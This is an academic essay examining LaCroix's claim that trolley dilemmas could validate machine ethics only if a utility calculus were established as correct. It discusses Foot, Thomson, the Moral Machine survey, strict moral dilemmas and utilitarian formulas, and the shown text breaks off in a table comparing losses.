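# When could trolley cases validate moral decisions? The ethical theory such a test presupposes

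## Trolley cases as tests, and the claim that a utility calculus would justify them

A trolley case is an imagined situation in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley, or tram, only by doing something that kills another person. Moral philosophers have argued over such cases since 1967. Trolley cases are one kind of sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several others; other kinds involve surgeons or judges. By the 2010s, researchers who build automated systems were also using trolley cases as tests. They presented a case to a machine, recorded which option it selected, and counted the selection as right or wrong.

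Counting an answer as right requires a standard of rightness. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix objected that these researchers had none. He allowed one exception. Dilemmas could validate moral decisions if someone had determined that the correct theory of ethics was a utility calculus, a procedure that ranks acts by the total or expected well-being they produce.

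Two branches of moral philosophy bear on that conditional. Normative ethics is the study of how people ought to act, and a normative theory is a general account of which acts are right, wrong or permissible. Utilitarianism, for example, judges acts by the well-being they bring about. Defenders of duty-based theories hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they would do more good overall. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know them. A person can have firm views in one branch and none in the other.

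### What Foot and Thomson used the cases for

Most of the discussion concerns two cases. In Switch, you are walking beside a trolley track. The driver of an approaching trolley has seen five workmen on the track ahead, tried the brakes, which failed, and fainted. The five cannot get off the track in time. You are next to a switch that can turn the trolley onto a spur. If you throw it, the trolley will instead kill one workman on the spur, who cannot get clear either.

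In Footbridge, you are standing on a bridge over the track, and a runaway trolley is again heading towards five workmen. There is no switch, and only a very heavy weight dropped in the trolley's path will stop it. The only one available is a very large man leaning over the railing beside you. A small shove would send him over, killing him and saving the five.

Thomson (1985) set out both cases in roughly this form in *The Trolley Problem*, as Bystander at the Switch and Fat Man. She thought that the bystander may throw the switch, and she reported that everyone she had asked about the second case said you may not shove the man. Both acts result in one death instead of five, so if both verdicts are correct, something other than the number of deaths must explain the difference.

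The tram case entered philosophy through an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) examined the doctrine that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though one may not aim at it. Catholic moralists used it to permit a hysterectomy that causes a fetus to die, and to forbid an operation that crushes the child's skull, even where the mother will otherwise die in labour. Foot compared two cases in which one life is exchanged for five. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. In the second, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot asked why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, when most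 of us would be appalled at the judge.

According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the judge needs his victim's death and the driver does not. Foot preferred a different explanation. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he is weighing one duty not to harm against another and ought to do the least harm he can. The judge is weighing a duty not to harm against a duty to give aid, which is generally less strict. To test the two explanations, Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect, so if intention were what mattered, the hospital would be free to go ahead. Foot judged that it is not.

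In *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays he edited, Lillehammer traces the name to a 1976 paper in which Thomson used it in honour of Foot's example. The same paper introduced Footbridge and argued against Foot's explanation. Thomson imagined Frank, a passenger on a trolley whose driver has just died of shock. Frank can turn the trolley and kill one person, or refrain and let five die. According to the lecture slides *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases*, she reasoned that if Foot is right, Frank may not turn the trolley, but he may, so Foot is wrong. In 1985 Thomson replaced Frank with the bystander and rejected a second explanation, the Kantian idea that the surgeon who cuts up one healthy man to save five patients uses him merely as a means. In her variant of the case, the spur loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would reach the five from behind if the lone workman's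 body did not stop it. The bystander then needs the workman there, just as the surgeon needs his donor, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

Her own proposal had two parts. The bystander redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and he does so by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Pushing the man off the bridge also redirects an existing threat, but shoving him infringes one of his rights even if he comes to no harm.

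Each of these arguments uses a verdict on a case as a premise to test a principle. A reader who does not share the verdict can therefore reject the argument, and some readers did. Foot had assumed that a doctor with a scarce drug must give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose and let the one who needs all of it die. Elizabeth Anscombe, in a reply printed directly after Foot's essay, saw nothing wrong with treating the one. Thomson herself, as Lillehammer notes, later came to deny that the bystander in Switch may throw the switch, so anyone who had taken her 1985 verdicts as the correct answers would have had to revise them.

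### How the cases became tests

A test instead takes the verdict as fixed and evaluates the agent who faces the case. Machine-learning researchers do most of their testing with benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset together with a measure of how well a system performs on it. The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures. Researchers show a system the pictures and count how often its first guess matches the label. The labels are the answer key, or ground truth, meaning the answers that the test counts as correct. In *A Category Mistake*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), LaCroix cites a finding that nearly 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. These labels can be wrong because there is a fact about what each picture shows.

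In work on dilemmas, "responses" can mean either people's answers, which researchers may collect and turn into an answer key, or the answers of the machine under test, which researchers mark against that key. These can be confused, but they can fail separately. A survey may describe public opinion accurately and still make a poor answer key for ethics, and a machine may match a poor key on every dilemma.

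Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what it ought to do. Validation therefore includes asking whether the specification is right. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical behaviour into robots, vehicles and software, describes a clear example of verification. Louise Dennis and colleagues proved mathematically that an autonomous aircraft would always choose the plan that broke the fewest of its ethical rules. Their proof does not show whether those were the right rules.

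Nallur found that the most popular way to answer that further question was to simulate a dilemma. He listed four common dilemmas, of which the trolley problem was the most popular. In the second, a robot must decide whether to risk itself in a burning room for an object its owner may or may not value. In the third, a care robot could lie to a patient for the patient's good. The fourth was a choice between baking a cake and killing someone. Builders deemed their implementation a success if the machine resolved the dilemma in a particular way, so the dilemma served as what Nallur called a "validation proxy". Of the ten implementations he compared in detail, three had gone through studies with human users, five had gone through simulations, and four had gone through neither.

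Nallur wrote that engineers feel they need benchmarks and that nobody had offered them an alternative to dilemmas, so they would keep using them. He also observed that the field had spent more effort on how to evaluate its systems than on which ethical theory to put into them, and that there was no consensus on the theory. These two observations are in tension. He remarked that dilemmas offer what he called, in his own quotation marks, a "neutral" and "objective" test whatever theory a machine implements. But philosophers had chosen the trolley cases because rival principles lead to different verdicts on them, or to the same verdict for different reasons. A test that is neutral between theories cannot take its correct answers from any one of them, and for Footbridge it is hard to see where else they would come from except a poll.

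Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) made an earlier and more careful case for testing with dilemmas in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, which came from a student project at the University of Bergen. They argued that some dilemmas can serve as benchmarks of ethical decision-making, and built a prototype public repository for them. They sorted dilemmas into kinds. Any person can resolve a common-sense dilemma, such as the choice between cake and death, but a machine can do so only if someone has programmed or trained it to. A machine-ethics dilemma arises only for artificial agents. Their example is a lorry that can take control from its driver when there are people in front of it. This feature would stop a terrorist from driving into a crowd, but it would also let hijackers halt the lorry by standing in the road. They thought that dilemmas from moral philosophy, including the trolley problem,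 were "less interesting" as benchmarks, since nobody expects a machine to compare ethical theories. In their conclusion, however, they allow such dilemmas to be used to showcase a system's advanced abilities.

The sorting matters because hardly anyone would dispute the right answers to the common-sense cases. The trolley problem has no such agreed answer, and an example in the same paper shows that choosing one requires an ethical theory. A car is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah, its passenger. Bjørgen and colleagues describe each option by eight features, marking each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Driving straight on scores 1 for harm to a person and for overriding the user's autonomy. Swerving scores 1 for harm to the owner or user, for damage to property, and for overriding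 autonomy. The lists show what is at stake in each option but do not rank the options. Bjørgen and colleagues write that the system can work out which action is best once it has a formal version of an ethical theory.

The largest source of human responses is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, presented as a "serious game" in ten languages. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident, with two pictures of how the accident might end. In one scenario the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred and went through 13 accidents in a session. The scenarios varied nine factors:

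- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- people crossing legally or jaywalkers
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status

The team gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. They estimated how much each factor changed the probability that respondents would spare a character, averaging over everything else in the scenario. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

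The strength of these preferences varied by country. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. The preference for saving humans over pets was markedly weaker in the Southern cluster. Respondents from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number. The team acknowledged that respondents had selected themselves, so the 39 million decisions are not a representative poll. In 2017 a German government commission had ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age, contrary to the respondents' clear preference. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not side with the public, but should expect to have to explain why if they don't. The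 website measured preferences, whereas Thomson asked whether a bystander *may* turn the trolley, and someone can think that he may without preferring that he does.

Researchers have made the same kind of comparison with language models. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three OpenAI models 41 trolley-type stories, treated data from human subjects as ground truth, and found the models substantially more utilitarian than people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. Most of these papers use ready-made scenarios and compare the models' answers with a supposed ground truth.

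### LaCroix's objection and its footnote

LaCroix's argument starts from the definition of a benchmark, which scores a system's answers against a key. ImageNet's key contains facts about pictures. When researchers use the Moral Machine's data as a key, it contains the outcomes that respondents preferred on average, and the system is scored on how close it comes to that average. Survey data then stand in for moral facts. On the Blog of the APA, he describes this substitution as a slide from one question to another. The researcher wants to know what the ethically correct decision is, but a survey could at most reveal what the majority prefers. Because this sample is unlikely to be representative and people only report their preferences, the researcher learns only what most respondents say they prefer. LaCroix sees some value in such data, but he objects when researchers present a measure of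 agreement with people as a measure of ethics. He adds that the more established the practice becomes, the harder it is for people in the field to notice the substitution.

LaCroix thinks a better sample or a panel of experts would not fix this, because the problem lies in what thought experiments are for. He calls them "intuition pumps", a term he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A philosopher varies a story until the reader's reaction changes, then asks which alteration caused the change. The result is a conditional claim that if you have certain intuitions, a particular analysis explains why you have them. LaCroix draws a comparison with the cases Edmund Gettier used in 1963 to attack the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In his view, those cases succeed because most philosophers share the intuition that the people in them lack knowledge, and we learn more from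 this about philosophers than about knowledge. He maintains that a trolley case likewise has no right answer by design, and that marking a machine on it is a "category mistake".

This account of what Foot and Thomson were doing is contestable. Thomson took it to be true that the bystander may turn the trolley, and inferred that Foot's explanation was false. She also treated it as given that shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights. Someone who argues this way thinks the cases have answers that people can sometimes see, and Thomson did not offer her principle as a diagnosis of her readers.

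However, the last step of the argument does not depend on the picture. Anyone who treats agreement on trolley cases as a mark of success must already have some basis for a view about which answers are correct. LaCroix says this presupposes that we "have already settled important meta-ethical questions". In the footnote to that sentence, he allows that dilemmas could serve as a validation tool if it were determined that a utility calculus is the correct normative theory, but says that "no such determination has been made".

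This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. With an established utility calculus, researchers wouldn't need human responses. They could compute the correct answers by comparing the well-being lost in one death with the well-being lost in five, and the objection to treating survey results as moral facts would no longer apply. Switch would also have a right answer, and would have had one all along, whatever Foot or Thomson designed it for, which is awkward for the claim that dilemmas have none. LaCroix introduces the utility calculus with the words "for example", and the reasoning doesn't depend on utilitarianism, so an established theory of another kind should work as well, provided it gives verdicts on the cases.

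He calls the missing determination "meta-ethical", which is misleading. Whether a utility calculus is the correct theory of right action is a question in normative ethics, and utilitarians and their duty-based opponents disagree about it. The metaethical question is whether any moral claim is true in any sense. If none were, no theory could be correct and there would be no correct answers for an answer key to record. The footnote therefore conflates two prerequisites, that moral questions have answers and that we know which theory gives them.

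Establishing that there are moral facts would not establish which normative theory is correct. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes or conventions. A realist may be sure that there is a fact about Footbridge but have no idea whether Foot's ranking of duties, Thomson's theory of rights or a sum of well-being gets it right, and so be unable to fill in the answer key. Metaethics is still relevant here in a smaller way, because one of its questions is how anyone could come to know that a normative theory is correct, and LaCroix's word "determined" implies such knowledge. If a utility calculus were correct but nobody had shown that it was, researchers would still have several candidate answer keys and no way to tell which one to use.

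## What validation requires, and whether moral dilemmas have right answers

A company could pick one of the candidate keys. Suppose it specifies that its machine should be utilitarian, then tests it on Switch and Footbridge. The specification requires throwing the switch and pushing the man, so if the machine does not push, the engineers have found a fault. Trolley cases work well for this kind of test, and nobody has to settle any ethical questions first. A second company, whose specification forbids pushing people off bridges, would find a fault in a machine that pushes. Each company can learn from the test whether its machine meets its specification, but not whether it chose the right specification.

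### Building the system correctly, and building the correct system

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, illustrate verification with a robot that keeps people away from hazards. When someone walks towards a dangerous spot, a planner proposes places where the robot could step in, and a supervising program ranks the proposals by the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first or second. Dennis and Fisher ran the supervising program through every possible ranking of two or three proposals and established that it selected a task that broke the third law only when every other task broke the first or second. Although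 complete for those cases, the check gives no support to Asimov's laws themselves, which they adopted "despite their obvious shortcomings".

Their other main example is a smart home programmed with the doctrine of double effect, which Foot had examined. In the formal version they used, a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. The engineers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They then tested the program with a fire at night, when people need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was both a bad effect and the means of escape, so the program, applying the principle exactly as written, classified the evacuation as impermissible. The engineers could not at first agree on a remedy, but they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights that is not a means to anything.

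Dennis and Fisher use this example to answer colleagues who think it is enough for the people affected to approve a system's values. They argue that many people would have approved this system's values. The example also shows that a test case can expose a bad specification. Anyone can see, without consulting double effect or any other theory, that a burning house should get its occupants out, so when the specification implied the opposite, it had to change. Dennis and Fisher had tested the autonomous aircraft in Nallur's survey in the same way, checking that in an emergency it would land on a public road only if it had no empty field to land in. In both tests they had identified the correct action beforehand, which they acknowledge is harder with well-known dilemmas, on which people disagree.

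Their idea of validation is narrower than the one in LaCroix's footnote. They ask whether a system's preferences match the values of the relevant stakeholders. That may be the only question to ask about a payroll program, but in ethics all the stakeholders can be satisfied and still be wrong, and LaCroix is concerned with the *correct* theory. He uses "verification" and "validation" for the same practice, but his concession only makes sense as a claim about validation, because engineers could check today whether a machine conforms to a utility calculus, even if no one has determined that the calculus is correct.

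### Five conditions

The burning house works as a test because several things are true of it at once. Validation by test cases depends on five conditions:

1. Moral claims can be true.
2. The test case has a determinate answer.
3. We know that answer on grounds independent of the test.
4. The system's answer indicates the property that the testers want to certify.
5. Success on the test cases carries over to other cases.

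None of these is unique to ethics, and it is easier to see how each can fail in subjects where nobody's moral views are at stake.

A medieval physician could have tested his students on which of the four humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile) a patient had in excess. The textbook would have supplied the answer key, and some students would have scored better than others. But no answer in the key would have been true, because illness does not come from an excess of humours. Some moral anti-realists think no moral judgement is true either.

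Arithmetic contains many truths, but some arithmetical questions have no single answer. Both 3 and −3 give nine when squared, and zero divided by zero has no value. Medical exam questions are a closer parallel to trolley cases. A real patient's fever and headache have a cause, even if the doctor doesn't know it. But if an examiner invents a patient and mentions only a fever and a headache, there is no fact about whether the patient has flu or malaria, because the examiner has specified nothing else that could settle it.

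A question can also have an answer that nobody knows. Every digit of pi has a definite value, but nobody can mark a machine's guess at a digit too far along to compute. The answers used for marking also have to come from somewhere other than the test. A hospital can evaluate software that looks for tumours by comparing its readings with biopsies. If the hospital used the software's own readings as the answer key, the software would be certain to get a perfect score, and the score would give no evidence of its accuracy.

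Even with a good answer key, a right answer may be weak evidence of the ability being tested. A pupil who writes 56 under 7 × 8 may have multiplied or may have memorised the answer sheet. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A pupil who did multiply may still make mistakes with larger numbers. LaCroix gives a similar example from image recognition, in which a system trained only on images of red apples might classify a green one as a pear.

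In a second paper, *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni argue that anyone who benchmarks ethics tacitly assumes that there are moral facts and that we have access to them. Both assumptions would hold if a utility calculus were established. The calculus still would not show how a machine reached its answers or what the machine would do in other situations, because those are facts about the machine. But none of this matters unless a dilemma can have a determinate answer.

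### Strict dilemmas and hard cases

In ordinary speech, a dilemma is any hard choice between unwelcome options. Philosophers also use the word in a strict sense, for a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things and can do each, but cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry adds that neither requirement may override the other. Plato described a man who lends you a weapon and asks for it back when he is out of his mind. You owe him the weapon, but your duty to protect people from harm plainly prevails, so this conflict of duties is not a strict dilemma. William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* contains a better candidate. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie that one of her two children may live, that she must choose which, and that both will die if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child, so ranking her duties cannot help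 her.

An agent who merely cannot tell which duty prevails does not face a strict dilemma, because her question, though hard, has an answer she has not found.

Trolley cases are hard, but Foot and Thomson, who made them famous, did not treat them as strict dilemmas. On their verdicts, the agent always has a permissible option, even if, as in Footbridge, it is only to stand still. LaCroix writes in his conclusion that researchers use dilemmas to provide "circumstances where no ethical option is available". That would be true of Switch only if throwing the switch and leaving it alone were both wrong, which Thomson never held, even though she changed her mind about the case.

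### The contradiction, and ways out of it

Many philosophers have doubted that strict dilemmas are possible, because a short derivation leads from them to a contradiction. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) gives the example of Mary, who has promised one friend to be at the airport at seven and another to be at the gym at seven, though the two places are far apart. A stands for Mary going to the airport on time, and B for her going to the gym on time. O(A) means that she ought to do A, and C(A) means that she can.

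1. O(A).
2. O(B).
3. Not C(A and B).
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). This is the agglomeration principle.
5. If O(X), then C(X), for any X. This is the principle that "ought" implies "can".
6. O(A and B), from 1, 2 and 4.
7. Not O(A and B), from 3 and 5.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Lines 1 to 3, which describe Mary's situation, lead to this contradiction only when combined with the two principles, so a philosopher can keep believing in strict dilemmas by giving up one of the principles.

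Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. He argued that someone in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each of the two things but does not think she ought to do both, just as she can do each but not both. Beirlaen thinks rejecting agglomeration altogether is too drastic. Suppose that Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. It follows that he ought to perform alternative service, but the standard proof combines the two obligations into one, so it fails without agglomeration. Beirlaen proposes that obligations combine only when the agent can fulfil them together, which preserves the inference about Smith without combining Mary's obligations. Other defenders of dilemmas, among them E. J. Lemmon, rejected "ought implies can" instead.

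Neither move blocks a second derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rates as the stronger of the two. It also uses two principles: no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever doing it necessarily involves. Mary ought to go to the gym at seven, which necessarily involves staying away from the airport then, so she ought to stay away from the airport. But she also ought to be at the airport at seven, so being there is both obligatory and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply by rejecting the second principle.

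In 1980, Ruth Barcan Marcus replied to the related charge that a moral code which produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Mary's rule is to keep her promises, and in a world where nobody's promises ever clashed, everyone could keep them all. The rule is therefore consistent, and Mary's dilemma comes from the facts. But knowing this does not help Mary decide where to go, or help us decide which principle to drop from the derivations.

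Opponents of strict dilemmas, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep the principles and deny that anyone is ever in Mary's position as lines 1 to 3 describe it. On their view, either one promise overrides the other, or her duty is only to keep one of the two. The second option has some intuitive support. If two people are drowning and you can reach only one, few would say that you do wrong whichever you save. You ought to save one of them. On this view, Sophie too ought to save one child or the other.

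Williams and Marcus thought that this leaves out the guilt that someone like Sophie will rightly feel whatever she does. If guilt is appropriate only when you have done wrong, then she does wrong either way. But an army medic who saves a life by amputating a leg without enough anaesthetic will feel terrible and has done nothing wrong, so feeling terrible is not enough for guilt. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord makes a similar point about what an agent may owe other people afterwards. Breaking a promise may leave you owing an explanation or an apology, but that shows that you were in a dilemma only if there are also grounds for blame or guilt. The two sides disagree about whether there are such grounds.

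Logic alone does not decide whether moral dilemmas have right answers. Conee argued that an obligatory act is one you perform in all of the morally best lives open to you. Two incompatible acts cannot both belong to all of those lives, so they cannot both be obligatory. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, objected that this argument works only if an act's moral status depends on how it compares with the alternatives. If a club absolutely forbade its members to break promises, for example, a member who had made two conflicting promises would have no permissible option, even if one option was better than the other. Conee thinks morality is unlike such a club, but Vallentyne replies that this depends on what the correct moral norms are, which a neutral party cannot settle.

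I find no way round this reply for anyone who builds a test.

Whether a moral dilemma has a right answer depends partly on which normative theory is correct, so nobody can establish that dilemmas have right answers before choosing a theory.

### Why a utility calculus leaves no strict dilemmas

If the correct theory is a maximising one, an option a is permissible if and only if V(a) ≥ V(b) for every alternative b, where V(a) is the well-being that a would produce. An option is obligatory if and only if it is the only permissible one, so two incompatible options cannot both be obligatory. Nor can every option be wrong, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member. Lines 1 and 2 of Mary's derivation are therefore never both true, and a utilitarian can accept agglomeration and "ought implies can" without contradiction.

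Suikkanen notes in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* that when several options have equally good consequences, classical utilitarianism makes each permissible and none obligatory. If a trolley will kill one of two strangers and nothing else differs, you may send it either way. If Sophie's children have equally good lives ahead of them, she may save either, but she may not refuse to choose. An answer key can record these verdicts, in Sophie's case by accepting two of her three options and rejecting the third.

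The reasoning assumes that the theory can compare every pair of options and that one option is at least as good as the rest. Suikkanen considers a theory on which the value of keeping promises and the value of preventing harm do not belong on one scale, and an option is wrong unless it ranks at least as high as every other. Dilemmas are then possible again, but there are too many of them. If you had promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon threatened her with 20 years of excruciating pain if you turned up, you would face a dilemma about whether to go, which is hard to believe. In the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Vallentyne discusses the case of infinitely many options with no best one, where we can be morally required only to come close to the maximum or do enough. Neither complication arises in a trolley case with two options and one scale of well-being.

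*Moral dilemmas and the limits of ethical theory* takes the opposite view, that no ethical theory, including utilitarianism, can avoid dilemmas. It connects dilemmas with agents who deliberate in non-ideal conditions. Real agents do have to decide without knowing the outcomes, but the outcomes in Switch and Footbridge are given.

Under a theory that allows strict dilemmas, a test could still have correct answers. If it is wrong to push and also wrong to stand by, it would be a mistake to deny either claim, so researchers could mark a machine's answers when they asked it to judge each option separately. They could not mark its choice if they made it pick one, because neither option would be correct.

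### No right answer, by design

LaCroix writes that "moral dilemmas have no right answer by design", and attaches the footnote about the utility calculus to the next sentence. If he means that a dilemma by its nature has no right answer, then dilemmas could not validate anything even if somebody determined that a utility calculus was correct, and the footnote would be false. He could keep both claims only by holding that a utility calculus cannot be correct, because it supplies answers where there are none. But then a remark about the purpose of thought experiments would have refuted utilitarianism, which LaCroix does not attempt to do. The later paper has the same difficulty, because LaCroix and Luccioni repeat that dilemmas have no right answer by design after explaining that utilitarianism would recommend acting in both Switch and Footbridge.

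An examiner can make a question unanswerable by leaving out information, as with the invented patient. Foot and Thomson instead specified who would die in each outcome and ruled out every other option. They designed their cases to make principles conflict, but a conflict between theories about a case is no evidence that the case has no answer. In 1919, astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun because Newton's and Einstein's theories implied different positions for them, and the stars had positions despite that disagreement. The astronomers could check their photographic plates, whereas for Footbridge we can consult only people's intuitions, which is a reason to doubt that we know the answer.

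On the Blog of the APA, LaCroix maintains that his objection does not depend on any particular view of what thought experiments are for. He writes that the key thing is that a moral dilemma is a dilemma. But he does not keep the two senses of the word separate. Trolley cases are dilemmas in the sense of hard choices, but a hard choice can have a right answer. Neither option is correct in a strict dilemma, but he would need to show that trolley cases are strict dilemmas, and a utilitarian will deny it.

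LaCroix's use of Daniel Dennett does not close the gap. Dennett, as LaCroix quotes him, regarded an intuition pump as "a persuader or pedagogical tool" rather than a means of discovery. But a question used to persuade people can still have an answer. Galileo, for example, used a persuasive thought experiment to address a factual question about how stones fall. He asked his readers to imagine tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because together they weigh more.

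In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that he knows it. LaCroix objects that epistemologists are still trying to define knowledge, so they cannot already know that Smith lacks it. He adds that if they all agreed to define knowledge as justified true belief, Smith would have knowledge and the case would no longer be a counterexample.

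This asks too much of a counterexample. People could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew what gold was made of, and someone can see that Smith was merely lucky without having a definition of knowledge. Agreeing on a new definition would change what the word "knowledge" meant, but not whether Smith was lucky. LaCroix is right that agreement among philosophers does not prove them correct, but that raises doubt about how they know the answer, not whether one exists. The Gettier cases are also an odd model for questions without answers, since so many philosophers accept the same answer to them.

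LaCroix himself supplies a weaker reading that removes the conflict with the footnote. A little earlier, he writes that a dilemma has no clear solution by design, then corrects himself: "or rather, it poses a problem that is inherently difficult, by design". On this reading, philosophers choose cases where rival principles or intuitions support different answers, so while the theories are in dispute, nobody can cite an answer that all sides must accept. There may still be an answer, and we could come to know it once someone has established the correct theory. This reading also fits his statement on the Blog of the APA that attempts to benchmark ethics "currently fail", which he calls a more modest conclusion than that they are impossible.

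On the weaker reading, he can no longer call it a category mistake to mark answers to dilemmas. It is a category mistake to ask what colour the number seven is, because no discovery could make the question sensible. Marking a machine on Footbridge before anyone has established an ethical theory is more like marking an examination before anyone has worked out the answers. The charge still applies to researchers who treat a survey as a record of moral facts, but not to those who take their answers from an ethical theory, who instead have to show that the theory is true.

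## How a utility calculus would mark trolley cases

Suppose someone has established that a utility calculus is the correct theory of right action, so that LaCroix's condition holds. The correct answer to some trolley cases would still depend on which utility calculus is used. According to LaCroix and Luccioni, certain forms of utilitarianism recommend acting in both Switch and Footbridge because five deaths are obviously worse than one. They rightly limit this claim to certain forms, since there are many utility calculuses, and they give different answers when the people on the tracks differ in age or the trolley might fail to stop.

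### Bentham's sum

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined utility as the property by which a thing tends to produce happiness, or prevent unhappiness, for the party whose interest is considered. He wrote that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. He gave no direct proof that we should judge actions by their utility because, he argued, "that which is used to prove every thing else, cannot itself be proved".

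The fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* explains how to calculate an act's utility. The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, you also need the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, which Bentham called fecundity, and the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not, which he called purity. The last factor is extent, the number of people the act affects. For one of these people, you value the pleasures and pains that the act produces, both at first and later, and subtract the total pain from the total pleasure. Then you do the same for everyone else affected and add up the results.

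In Switch, you might start with the lone workman. Throwing the switch gives him a moment of terror and deprives him of whatever pleasures the rest of his life would have brought, less its pains. He will feel nothing once he is dead, so if only pleasure and pain matter, dying is bad for him almost entirely because of what he misses. You would then count his family's grief. Throwing the switch spares the five and their families the same kinds of harm. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through all this before every moral judgement, and the bystander has no time for it, but a researcher writing an answer key has time.

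### The formula and its parts

Modern utilitarians usually replace Bentham's list with a formula for expected total well-being:

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ wᵢ(s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* is an outcome it might have, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and wᵢ(s) is the well-being of person *i* in that outcome. The right-hand sum adds up everyone's well-being in a single outcome, and the left-hand sum averages these totals, weighting each by its probability. As under any maximising theory, an act is right if no alternative has a higher value, which here is this average.

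Anyone using the formula must decide who is on the list of individuals, what well-being consists in, how to compare one person's well-being with another's, whether to combine the amounts by simple addition, and how to deal with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry similarly separates the classic utilitarianism of Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can give up one claim and keep others.

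One of the eleven is hedonism, the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad. Robert Nozick challenged it by imagining a machine that would make people believe they were winning Nobel prizes and spending time with friends, and would give them all the pleasure of really doing so. Many people would refuse to be connected, which suggests that they care about more than pleasure. Preference utilitarians say instead that well-being consists in getting what you want, and most of us want real friends. Others add knowledge, freedom or achievement to the list of goods. If five contented users of the machine are on the main track and one person with an ordinary life is on the spur, a hedonist who thinks that all six enjoy themselves equally will throw the switch, but someone who thinks that a deluded life has less than a fifth of the value of a real one will not.

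Adding also requires a common unit. If we want to know which of two things Jones prefers, we can ask her to choose between them. But if Jones wants something done and Smith wants it not done, we can't learn whose preference is stronger from any choice that either of them makes alone. Utilitarians have proposed many solutions, each of which has been criticized, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The problem is easy to overlook in trolley cases because everyone stands to lose a life. But if the man on the spur got six times as much out of each remaining year as any of the others, and they all had equally long to live, his death would be a greater loss than the other five together. The usual way to avoid this is to assume that a year of life is worth the same to everyone. I will assume this too, for convenience, though nobody has confirmed it by measurement.

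### Lives, years and probabilities

If the six people also have equally long to live, the answer to both Switch and Footbridge is to act, because one person dies instead of five. But if the five are old and have 5 years left each, while the one on the spur is young and has 60, acting saves 25 years of life and loses 60.

| What the calculus adds up | Loss if you throw the switch | Loss if you do not | Answer |
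|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 5 | Throw it |
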